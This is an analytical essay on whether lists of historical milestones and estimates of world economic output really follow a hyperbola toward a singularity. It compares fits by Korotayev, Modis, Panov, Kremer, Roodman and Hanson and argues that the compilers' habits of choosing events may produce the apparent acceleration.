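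The choice of starting year for each rate doesn't cause this disagreement. An average rate over an interval arguably belongs to the interval's midpoint, and Korotayev notes that using the midpoint would bring the constant for Panov's list closer to 1 than to 2. With the same t*, the time left at the midpoint is shorter by half an interval, so the constant falls by exactly 0.5, from 2.054 to 1.554 for Modis's list. Each interval still gives the same singularity date.

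R-squared is little help in choosing between dates. Refitting Modis's 26 intervals with t* fixed at different values gives the following results.

| Singularity date | R-squared | Growth of the event rate in 2000 | Next doubling after 2000 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.9988 | 10% a year | 5 years |
| 2029 | 0.9989 | 3.4% a year | 14.5 years |
| 2050 | 0.9988 | 2% a year | 25 years |
| 2100 | 0.9984 | 1% a year | 50 years |

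The fits are almost equally close, but their growth rates in 2000 differ by a factor of ten. With a typical error of about 20% per interval, a conventional 95% range for t* runs from about 2002 to 2073, assuming the errors are independent and the curve is a hyperbola.

A single milestone can also change the singularity date substantially. Modis's last entry, the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, is dated 5 years before 2000. Without it, the list has no interval starting in 1950, and the best-fitting singularity date moves from 2029 to the early 2000s. "Years before present" is also slightly ambiguous on this list, because Korotayev suspects that Modis compiled a first version a few years before 2000 and did not update all the ages.

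The last interval on Panov's list runs from the information revolution in 1950 to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. With Panov's constant of 1.886, this interval alone gives a singularity date of 2027. The one before it, from 1835 to 1950, gives 2052, and the one from 1500 to 1835 gives 2132. Ending the last interval one year later moves its singularity date almost two years later. If Panov had ended it with the spread of the Internet in 1995, the date would have been 2035.

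### The same list, two singularity dates

Panov had calculated a date himself by another method. He assumed that each phase of evolution is shorter than the last by a constant factor α, so that the time before singularity at the nth event is

t* − tₙ = T/αⁿ,

where T is the whole period since life began, about 4 billion years. He found α = 2.67 and a singularity in 2004. Korotayev's fit to the same list gives 2027. After the Communist collapse in 1991, Panov's formula left only 13 years for an unlimited number of further revolutions. By the time the papers that Korotayev cites for the date appeared, in 2005, it had already passed.

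Other calculations have put the singularity at different dates. The American historian Henry Adams made two calculations in 1909 and got 1921 and 2025. Sergey Grinchenko, a Russian researcher, got 1981 from a series of evolutionary steps he published in 2001. The historian Akop Nazaretyan nevertheless wrote that researchers had agreed almost unanimously on the middle of the 21st century. Korotayev points out that most of the people Nazaretyan named had never calculated a date for the singularity, and that Panov, who had calculated one, got 2004.

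Korotayev was impressed that Modis's list, Panov's list and the population formula of 1960 gave 2029, 2027 and 2027. Modis and Panov had worked independently and from different sources, and neither had fitted this equation. Korotayev had doubted both lists until he saw how similar the results were. But he also warned that the close agreement on the date was largely a coincidence. It has to be, because if the 95% range for the date from Modis's list is about 70 years wide, two such lists will usually differ by much more than two years.

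Korotayev has a better argument that the milestones and population are connected. Alexey Fomin calculated that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. The intervals between the revolutions shrank by about the same factor. When population grows hyperbolically, the time it takes to multiply by a fixed factor shrinks by that same factor each time. If each revolution raises population by this factor, and more people bring the next revolution sooner, both series will have the same singularity date. This would explain the milestones in human history but not those from the billions of years before people existed, for which there is no comparable population count. It would also tie the milestones to a population curve that no longer fits the data.

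### A turning point instead of an explosion

Korotayev interprets t* as a sign of an inflection point, after which global evolution slows down over the long term. He does not expect the rate of events to become infinite or even to rise by several orders of magnitude. His main evidence is that population began to depart from its hyperbolic trend in the early 1970s, about half a century before the trend's singularity date. He dates the inflection in both population and world economic output to 1973 and cites studies that find slower scientific, technological and economic growth since then. Modis also interprets the fastest change on his list, around 2000, as a midpoint followed by a slowdown.

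This is more plausible than an infinite rate, because every real process must leave the hyperbola before t*. But the slowdown doesn't come from the fit, because a hyperbola has no inflection point and can't be used to predict one. If t* could be anywhere from 2002 to 2073, a turn half a century earlier could be anywhere from the 1950s to the 2020s. The milestones don't narrow this range much. Korotayev's formula predicts intervals of 63 years after 1900 and 38 years after 1950. The intervals on Modis's list are 50 and 45 years, so the first is shorter than predicted and the second is longer.

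If the formula had continued to hold after 1995, the next milestones would have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026. Testing this would require a rule, chosen in advance, for what counts as a milestone. Without one, supporters of Kurzweil's reading and of Korotayev's could each find confirmation in the same years.

### Counting forward from the Big Bang

The time axis can also start at a past singularity. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, lists phases of cosmic history from the first instants to the formation of later generations of stars. The rate of new phases slows down, and he fits it with

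rate = 0.549/x,

where x is the time since the Big Bang. The R-squared is 0.999996. Korotayev calls this a striking symmetry with life on Earth, where the rate rises in the same way as t* approaches.

The paper warns that the correlation "seems too good" and largely follows from how it defines the rate. When each phase lasts far longer than everything before it, the length of a phase is almost equal to the time at its end. The rate, which is one divided by the length, is then almost one divided by the time, whatever the events are.

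The constant shows the same thing. Here the rate belongs to the middle of each phase. Suppose a phase starts at time s and ends at ks, where k is some number greater than 1. Its midpoint is (k + 1)s/2 and its rate is 1/((k − 1)s), so the rate times the midpoint is

(k + 1)/(2(k − 1)).

This is 0.61 for k = 10 and 0.501 for k = 1,000, and it approaches 0.5 as k grows. Korotayev's quark epoch, for instance, runs from a trillionth of a second to ten millionths of a second, so k is ten million. A list made up mostly of such phases will give a constant slightly above 0.5 even if someone chooses the boundaries at random.

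The paper's alternative test numbers the events and checks whether the time since the Big Bang grows by a constant factor from each event to the next. For ten events, the factor was about 40 million and the R-squared was 0.97, though the R-squared again partly reflects the wide span of the data.

The milestone lists for Earth have the same problem in a milder form. If the time before the singularity shrinks by a factor k from one milestone to the next, the constant in Korotayev's formula is k/(k − 1), which is 2 when k is 2 and 1.5 when k is 3. The constants of 2.054 and 1.886 therefore mean that both compilers chose events whose time before the singularity roughly halves at each step. This spacing almost guarantees an exponent close to 1. For the exponent to reach even 1.1 over eight orders of magnitude, the spacing would have to change enormously from the start of the list to the end.

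The age of an event also limits how long the interval after it can be. If a list includes an event from 50 years ago and a later one, the interval between them must be less than 50 years. For an event from a billion years ago, the limit is too long to matter in practice. The last intervals on any list that continues almost to the present therefore have to be short, which contributes to the apparent acceleration before anyone fits a curve.

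### Four percent beyond the data

The choice of axis also changes how far a forecast appears to extend. The doomsday forecasters' figure of 4% is about right in calendar time, since the 69 years from 1958 to 2026.87 are 3.5% of the time from year 0 to 1958.

The forecast extended much further in growth than in years. With its exponent rounded to 1, the formula has population doubling 4.9 times between year 0 and 1958, and another 6.3 times by the start of 2026. In the remaining ten and a half months it doubles an unlimited number of times. On the paper's log-log plot, the stretch from 1958 to the start of 2026 is about 1.3 times as wide as the whole stretch covered by the data. The forecast therefore covered more doublings than the data did, at growth rates that the world's population had never sustained.

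A similar problem affects charts of the world economy. The essayist Scott Alexander plotted the time world output took to double against the number of years before 2020, which he chose as a convenient year close to the present. Both axes were logarithmic. The points followed a fairly straight line until about 1960, apparently headed for a singularity in the early 21st century. After that, doubling times stopped falling, and the recent points lay far from the line.

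A reader redrew the chart with 2050 and then 2100 as the origin. The recent points moved closer together, and a straight line passed near most of them. The table shows why. If doubling times are proportional to the time left until the origin, they must fall between 1960 and 2010 by the factor in the last column.

| Origin of the axis | Years left in 1960 | Years left in 2010 | Required fall in doubling time |
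|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60 | 10 | a factor of 6 |
| 2050 | 90 | 40 | a factor of 2.3 |
| 2100 | 140 | 90 | a factor of 1.6 |

If the economy had doubled every 20 years throughout this period, the last point would be six times too high on the first chart. On the third it would be only 1.6 times too high, which is easy to overlook among rough estimates from earlier centuries. The origin also determined where the line seemed to lead, since a straight line on such an axis always reaches zero at the origin. Doubling times stopped falling after 1960 whichever origin is used, but the size of the break on the chart depends on that choice.

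If we plot growth against size, we can distinguish hyperbolic, exponential and logistic growth without choosing t₀ or t*. Alexander pointed to another version of his chart that showed the same pattern with the size of the economy, instead of the date, on the horizontal axis.

For a milestone list, an event's position in the sequence can take the place of size. The intervals on Modis's list shrink by an average factor of about 2.1 from each event to the next, whatever year one counts from, but they still depend on which events the compiler included.

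## Do lists of historical milestones show acceleration or the habits of those who compile them?

Compilers of milestone lists pick a few dozen events from billions of years. If the intervals between those events shrink towards the present, the pace of change may have increased, or compilers may have included more events from the recent past because they know it better. Telling these explanations apart requires examining how the lists were made and what a list would look like if the compiler's habits alone shaped it.

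### How Modis and Panov chose their events

Modis gathered 302 events from about fifteen timelines, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he sorted them into time buckets that are wider for older events, looked for clusters, and made each cluster one "canonical" milestone. This produced 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet, with 2000 as the present. Korotayev analysed a version with 27 milestones, which leaves out the Big Bang.

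Modis acknowledges that only Sagan's timeline covered the whole period with dates. Boyer's had no dates, so Modis added them, and another timeline consisted of Modis's own guesses. One source was a biology professor's class assignment, posted on the Internet. Modis (2006) complains in *The Singularity Myth* that Kurzweil then added Modis's average of the earlier timelines as a further source and claimed to have 15 independent sources.

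The clusters combine events that are far apart. One milestone, dated 1,440 years before 2000, covers the invention of zero, the fall of the western Roman empire in 476 and the Muslim conquests, which began about 160 years later, in the 630s. Yet the last three milestones, in 1900, 1950 and 1995, count separately although they span only 95 years. Averaging also moves dates, so the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago, although Panov's list has the more usual 66 million.

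Some entries have changed a lot between versions. In Korotayev's copy, people learned to start fires 19,200 years ago and invented agriculture 11,000 years ago. Modis's 2012 list has the same two dates with the labels swapped. The swap doesn't affect a fitted curve, which depends only on the dates. The 2012 list also dates the start of spoken language to 2.2 million years ago, but *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates it to 300,000 years ago.

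Panov's list has 20 entries, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. According to Korotayev, 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists, nine were translations into Russian and three were in English. Many of his dates are ranges, such as 590 to 510 million years ago for the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared.

The table counts the entries on both lists for each tenfold step back from 2000, using the middle of Panov's ranges.

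| Years before 2000 | Modis (27 entries) | Panov (20 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 2 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 4 | 2 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 | 2 |

Both compilers kept two to four events for almost every step, whether the step covered 900 years or nine billion. The counts vary less than they would if the events fell at random along a logarithmic axis.

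### A list that accelerates by construction

Suppose a compiler keeps the same number of events, n, for every tenfold step back in time and spaces them evenly on a logarithmic axis. Each event is then q = 10^(1/n) times as old as the next one. The gap between an event of age a and the next event is

a − a/q = a(1 − 1/q),

which is a fixed share of the event's age. The rate of events is therefore C/a, with a constant C = q/(q − 1), and this hyperbola becomes infinite in the year in which the compiler made the list. The derivation uses only the compiler's habit and would work for any history.

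Modis's list goes from 10 billion years to 5 years in 26 steps, so the average ratio q is the 26th root of two billion, or about 2.3. That gives 2.8 events per factor of ten and a constant of about 1.8. Korotayev fitted the same list, counting time from 2029, and got a constant of 2.054.

Forgetting alone could make a list of milestones appear to accelerate. Suppose notable events have always happened at a constant rate of λ a year, and a compiler includes an event that happened a years ago with probability c/a, where c is a constant. An event ten times as old then has a tenth of the chance of being included. The expected number of entries between ages a and 10a is λc ln 10, the same for every tenfold step, so the list would show hyperbolic growth even though the rate of events never changed.

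The R-squared of 0.999 for both lists does not rule this out. If each event's age were a random fraction of the previous event's age, anywhere between 0 and 1, a hyperbola ending at the present would typically fit the list with an R-squared of about 0.97 over the period Modis covers. If the compiler also avoided very small and very large steps, so that each event was between 1.5 and 3.5 times as old as the next, the R-squared would rise to about 0.999. On Modis's list, 24 of the 26 steps are in this range. His method makes such spacing more likely, because its buckets widen with age and so merge old events that would count separately if they were recent.

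The simple model puts the singularity in the year a list was compiled, but Korotayev's fits to the lists gave 2029 and 2027. The difference comes from the newest entries. A compiler working in 2000 who kept to a ratio of 2.3 would have followed the event from 50 years earlier with events from about 22, 10 and 4 years earlier. After that event, Modis lists only the Internet, from 5 years earlier.

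Compilers may hesitate to call something historic until a few decades have passed. If they space events evenly on a logarithmic scale of age plus 29 years, a curve fitted to a list made in 2000 will have its singularity in 2029. Real hyperbolic acceleration toward that date would produce the same list, so a single list can't be used to tell whether the acceleration is real or comes from the compilers' habits.

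### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, found a similar pattern in the last 40,000 years and questioned it himself. In his essay *2006*, on the past and future of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) measures history in 80-year lifetimes, counting back from a point around 2040 that he calls Omega. Major developments seem to fall at 512 lifetimes before Omega, then 256, 128 and so on.

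Modern humans start to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before Omega, agriculture begins at 128, writing at 64 and Greek democracy at 32. The second industrial revolution comes at two lifetimes, in 1880, and nuclear deterrence and the first spacecraft at one, in 1960. The personal computer and the World Wide Web come at half a lifetime, in 2000. He expected many computers to have more raw computing power than a human brain in 2020, and asked whether self-improving machines would start a runaway evolution in about 2030.

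Schmidhuber asks readers to allow an error of not much more than 10% for each date. This is generous when the dates are only a factor of 2 apart. An event placed at random on the logarithmic timeline has about a 29% chance of falling within 10% of one of these dates. With four candidate events per period, the chance that at least one fits is about 75%.

Each entry also covers several events. The entry for 1400, eight lifetimes before Omega, includes the Mongol Empire, guns, Chinese and European voyages, the Renaissance and the Reformation. The Mongol Empire was largest in about 1280, which is almost 20% further from Omega than 1400 is, and the Reformation began in 1517, which is almost 20% closer.

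Schmidhuber tells readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see Omega, so he might have chosen patterns that suited him. He also suggests that people and societies may give equal memory to time intervals that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. Important events would then always seem to accelerate towards the present, which might explain why there have always been prophets announcing the end.

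Modis raised the same doubt about his own work in 2012. He asked whether the crowding of milestones might be "simply a matter of perception", since people are more aware of recent events and remember fewer old ones, and he thought this could explain the whole pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. His 2026 list includes social media in the same entry as AI and big data.

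### Rates plotted against their own intervals

Biologists have argued for decades about a related problem. In *Rates of Evolution* (1983), the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared how fast animals' bodies change in laboratory experiments, in newly colonized habitats and in the fossil record. He found higher rates over shorter intervals. He attributed this to researchers comparing a narrow range of changes over a huge range of times, and to changes in opposite directions cancelling out over long intervals. He concluded that researchers need to scale rates by interval length before comparing them.

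Stephen Jay Gould replied in a 1984 paper that the smooth curve of evolutionary rates was "a psychological and mathematical artifact". It is psychological because people notice changes of moderate size. Very small changes escape attention, and after a very large one, researchers may no longer treat the animals as versions of the same thing. The curve is also mathematical because calculating a rate means dividing the change by time. If one lineage grows 10% larger in ten years and another does so in ten million, their rates differ by a factor of a million even though the amount of change is the same.

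In *Noise Leads to the Perceived Increase in Evolutionary Rates Over Short Time Scales* (2024), Brian O'Meara and Jeremy Beaulieu identified measurement error as another reason evolution appears faster over shorter intervals. If a measurement has a 5% error regardless of the interval, a lineage that never changed can appear to change by 0.5% a year over ten years, but by only 0.005% a year over a thousand. Dividing a fixed error by time produces a hyperbola. When they randomly reassigned the measured changes to different intervals, they got almost the same curve as from the real data.

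For milestones, the amount of change is always one event, so the rate is one divided by the interval between events. The horizontal axis shows the time left before the singularity, which also includes this interval. At the start of an interval, the time left equals that interval plus all the time after it, and on Modis's list the interval makes up about half of the total. The two axes would therefore be closely related even if the events were unconnected.

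### Two lists without a common source

Korotayev's main defence of the lists is that Modis and Panov worked independently. He compared their references and found no overlap. Only one entry, the origin of life four billion years ago, has nearly the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov seven, and few correspond. The curves fitted to the two lists still agree closely, and Korotayev took this as evidence of a real regularity in evolution.

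The comparison rules out copying, and the agreement between the curves is hard to explain if both men were merely guessing. It fits two other explanations. The men may have shared a habit of spacing events by age, which would make their lists agree on spacing and disagree on content, as these do. Or history may really have accelerated and had many more important events than either man could include, in which case two samples from it would contain different events with similar spacing.

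The lists also have more in common than their references suggest. Fifteen of Panov's 20 entries mark the start of a named period, such as the Mesozoic, the Upper Palaeolithic or the Middle Ages. Scientists in Russia and the West learn most of the same periods, which get shorter towards the present, partly because younger rocks and documents survive better and allow finer divisions. A compiler who relies on the standard periods adopts this spacing even without seeing another milestone list.

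Some evidence for acceleration is stronger than the fit. On Panov's dates, about 1.4 million years separate the first stone tools from standardized, symmetrical ones. Writing is only about 5,000 years old. The engineer Konrad Zuse completed the first working program-controlled computer in 1941, and the Internet was in wide use about 55 years later. Forgetting can't easily explain this difference in pace, because stone tools last and archaeologists dig them up. If early toolmakers had changed their designs every century, some of the variety should have survived.

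This evidence shows that technology changes faster now than in the Stone Age, but not that the pace followed a hyperbola. It is equally consistent with a slow pace among foragers, a faster one among farmers and a much faster one in industrial societies.

A possible cause of acceleration is that people make new things by combining old ones. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, start from the idea that M existing elements can form a number of combinations that grows exponentially with M. If a fixed share of these combinations succeeds, the number of milestones follows

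dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M,

where ν sets the time scale and α measures how easily combinations succeed. Each new milestone multiplies the rate of further milestones by 1 + α. Their fits give a factor of 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. The rate of milestones then rises hyperbolically, while their total number grows only with the logarithm of the time left.

The model shows how a real hyperbola could arise, but its fit to the lists isn't evidence that one did, because a compiler with a logarithmic memory would produce the same pattern. In both cases the total number of events grows with the logarithm of time, so equal ratios of time contain equal numbers of events. Bellina and colleagues add that real events come one at a time, and the step-by-step version of their equation never becomes infinite at a finite date. They therefore warn against using their fitted values for long-term predictions.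 They also think Korotayev was wrong to treat milestones and population as products of the same process, because the hyperbola describes the rate at which milestones occur but the size of the population.

### Modis's curve of change

Modis accepts that change has accelerated but thinks that it follows an S-curve whose steepest part is about now. He defines the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change from each is

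change = I/ΔT,

where I is the common importance and ΔT is the interval to the next milestone. He plots this against the milestone's number in the sequence and fits the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic.

On this definition, change is the event rate multiplied by a constant. Nobody measured change separately, so the statement that it has peaked means only that the intervals between chosen events have stopped shrinking. The assumption that all the events are equally important, including the first flowering plants and the Internet, is also hard to check.

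The method does make dated predictions, which most milestone charts do not. The 2012 chapter compares the bell curve with an exponential in the milestone number:

| Next milestones after 1995 | Bell curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |

Under the exponential, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite within another year. Modis updates his 2002 forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* and notes that the exponential's first three milestones, which he dates there to 2008, 2015 and 2018, had not appeared. He still expected the next milestone around 2033, possibly as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

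Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone reached in 2023, 28 years after the previous one in 1995. The bell curve had forecast an interval of 38 years (2033) and the exponential one of 14 years (2009). The 28-year interval is closer to the bell curve's forecast in both years and ratio, which counts against the runaway exponential. But Modis made the forecast and also decided what fulfilled it, and when. He has moved most of the cluster once expected around 2033 to the next milestone, which he now dates to 2050–2052 and expects to include bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

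The new study starts with the domestication of fire and has only 14 milestones, drawn from 128 events. Modis kept Sagan's and Boyer's lists and wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. He also used 25 events from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. A language model learns from existing texts, including histories and probably earlier milestone lists, so it is likely to repeat the habits of human compilers.

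The falling half of the bell curve has no data yet. The last three intervals on the new list are 46, 46 and 28 years, so by Modis's measure the most recent change is the largest. The change due to AI can't be calculated until the next milestone arrives. The estimated peak has moved from the mid-1990s in the 2012 chapter to between the Internet and AI, or around 2015, in the new fits. As with other early logistic fits, a later turning point would be hard to rule out.

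Modis points out that the peak coincides with the lives of the baby boomers, who will have seen more change than anyone before or after them. If Schmidhuber's suspicion is right, compilers in every generation will find the greatest change in their own lifetimes.

### Counting innovations per person

The physicist Jonathan Huebner used a much longer list and found a decline instead of acceleration. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then fell. United States patents per person also peaked, in the early 20th century.

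Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and did not measure innovation. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more progress happens inside machines, where people don't notice it. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, thought it better to track capabilities such as transport speed or the cost of computing, only some of which grew exponentially.

Huebner's result depends heavily on how many innovations a history book includes from each period. World population grew by a factor of more than four between 1873 and 2005. If the editors had included the same number of innovations for every year of that period, the rate per person would have fallen by more than three quarters, even if people had become no less inventive. Modis's list appears to show acceleration instead because it has similar numbers of events for periods of very unequal length.

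Dividing by population also changes the measure from total innovations to innovations per person. A growing population can produce more innovations in total while each person produces fewer, so Huebner's decline could be real even if the overall pace of change is increasing.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

A researcher could avoid judging importance by counting everything that meets a rule fixed in advance. Patent counts come close to this, because an office grants patents under published rules and keeps the old ones on file. Bellina and colleagues found that patents in the United States record grew exponentially, quickly until about 1860 and more slowly afterwards. The number of distinct technology codes assigned to patents grew roughly linearly until 1980. Neither series is hyperbolic. These counts don't depend on what a compiler remembers, but they are only a rough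 measure of invention, because patent laws and companies' reasons for filing have changed over time.

A rule for choosing prehistoric milestones would have to be limited to things that survive equally well from every period compared. For example, researchers could count the distinct ways of making stone tools at sites of different ages, using one definition of a technique and adjusting for the number of sites excavated. Tracking a measured quantity such as energy use per person avoids having to choose events, though estimates for early periods are rough.

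Another test compares lists compiled in different years. If history follows a real hyperbola, the lists should give the same singularity date, but if compilers space events by age, the date should move forward with the year of compilation. A plain hyperbola fitted to the 14 milestones of Modis's newer list has its singularity in about 2038, compared with 2029 for his older one. If the date moved with the compiler, the newer list would give a date in the early 2050s. The result lies between 2029 and that date and has a standard error of about ten years, so this first attempt can't decide the question.

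A clearer test would be to apply the same procedure to older chronologies of world history, such as ones printed in 1800, 1900 and 1950. If each predicted singularity also fell a few decades after the list was published, the compilers' habits of selection would be the better explanation. If they all fell in the 21st century, that would be evidence of real acceleration, since compilers in 1800 could not have known when it would end.

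## Does world economic output follow a hyperbola or a series of steps?

World economic output is a quantity, so studying it doesn't require deciding which events count as milestones. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas early doublings must have taken thousands of years. Growth has sped up, but researchers disagree about how. The growth rate may have risen continuously with the size of the economy, as on a hyperbola. Or it may have stayed roughly steady for long periods and jumped a few times, mainly with farming and with industry. A hyperbola implies a date for a singularity, while a series of steps doesn't show whether or when another step will come.

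### More people, more ideas

An economic theory supports the case for a hyperbola. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) combined two assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. The second, from Malthus, is that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence.

Let Y be output, P population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is

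Y = A × P^α,

where α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. If output per person always returns to subsistence, P^(1−α) is proportional to A, so population grows in step with technology. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to P. Population then also grows at a rate proportional to P, and so does output, because output per person is constant.

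A more general version of this result is

growth rate = sY^B,

where s and B are constants. Kremer's simplest case has B = 1, and B is lower if each discovery makes the next one harder. The population formula of 1960 came from the same equation.

Under this equation, Y^(−B) falls by the same amount, sB, every year. If B is above 0, it reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, after

1/(B × g) years,

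where g is today's growth rate. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. The table applies this to an economy that is growing at 3% a year today.

| B | Growth rate once output has doubled | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 33 |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 61 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 333 |
| 0 | 3% | never |

With a small B, the singularity date may be centuries away.

Kremer tested the theory on population estimates going back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. This comparison supports the link between people and ideas without relying on a fitted curve, but it doesn't show that the link between output and population still holds in rich countries.

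### Roodman's random-growth model

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) fitted the equation to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated each observation's distance from it as a separate error. Roodman added random shocks to growth itself, so that a plague or an invention changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. In simulated histories that all start from the same point, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one and is still finite in 5000 CE in others.

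His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median singularity date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. These figures allow for random shocks and for errors in the fitted constants, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), shows how the date depends on the data.

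| Data | B | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE to 2019, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2019, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| An alternative series by the economist Brad De Long, to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Someone using the preferred series in 2000 would have predicted a singularity in 2031, 31 years away. Adding data through 2019 moved the date to 2047, still 28 years away. Roodman reissued the paper in 2026 without changing the 2047 date.

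The date keeps moving because growth has not sped up as the equation requires. Roodman also fits a simple hyperbola to the data, which reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. (All amounts are in 1990 dollars.) The same curve gives about $79 trillion for 2019, close to the actual $73.6 trillion. But on the curve, output is growing by 6.4% a year by then, while actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. As with the population formula in the 1980s, the growth rate no longer matched the curve, although the total was still close to it. For 2026, the curve gives $133 trillion, but output would have reached only about $95 trillion even if it had kept growing at its 2000–2019 pace.

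Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is a weak test, because Roodman fitted the model to this same history and the simulations vary by thousands of years. He also ran a stricter test, fitting the model only to the data before each observation and checking where the new observation fell. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and all four since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than past growth would imply.

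### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes history as a few periods of exponential growth. In each period, or mode, output doubles in a fixed time. A faster mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and eventually dominates it. Hanson's preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant |
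|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this version, the change from farming to industry is very gradual and was only half complete in 2020, so the industrial doubling time is much shorter than any the world economy has had.

The three-mode formula had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola that became infinite in 2004. But the formula has eight adjustable constants and the hyperbola only two or three, so a closer fit was to be expected.

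Hanson then asked what a fourth mode would look like. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He added a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as the mode before hunting. If growth speeds up by one of these three factors in the next mode, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when that mode would arrive, he assumed that industry would multiply output as much as an earlier mode had. This gave 1976 and 1996, which have already passed, and 2072 when he used brain growth as the earlier mode. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

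The forecast looks precise because the few past ratios happen to be similar. Suppose we leave out brains and treat the ratios from the two economic transitions as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A standard 95% range for the next doubling time then runs from about 12 years, which is slower than the industrial mode, to less than an hour.

The result also depends on what counts as a mode. Hanson's four-mode version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. It splits the industrial era into a mode with a doubling time of 58 years, dominant from 1730, and one with a doubling time of 15 years, dominant from 1903. In this version, the last speed-up was only a factor of 4, and the possible doubling times for the next mode range from under three weeks to four years. In the abstract of the final version of the paper, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests"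 a new mode within the next century.

In a hold-out test, Hanson fitted both versions to data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth over the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. Both versions overestimated growth after 2000, as did Roodman's hyperbola. The four-mode version implies growth of 4.6% a year, and the three-mode version implies about 5% in 2000, rising to 5.5% in 2020.

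### Does a positive B rule out steps?

In 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence that the growth rate had been proportional to output for most of history, and rejected it. He thought growth before the industrial era might have been roughly steady between a few jumps, or irregular but below some rough maximum. The early data were too poor to tell. The apparent hyperbola depended heavily on the industrial revolution, and Kremer's regression showed little more than an increase in the growth rate. Garfinkel also collected radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought a distinct acceleration in several regions.

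Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested whether B equals 1, but that the important question is whether B is above 0. His own estimate of 0.55 is well below 1 but still leads to a singularity. He also objected that Garfinkel's alternatives had no explicit model of random errors, so nobody could say how much better one account fits than another. But he found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave substantial weight to the possibility that all such episodes are in the past.

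Any B above 0 means accelerating growth, as Roodman says, but a positive B fitted to the whole series doesn't show that the acceleration was continuous. In Roodman's data, output grew by an average of 0.05% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1820 and 2.3% a year from 1820 to 2019. If growth had been constant at each of these rates, with a single jump in 1820, B would be 0 within each period. But fitting a straight line to the logarithms of growth and output across both periods, using observations at equal ratios of output, would still give a B of 0.52, nearly the same as Roodman's, with an R-squared of 0.73.

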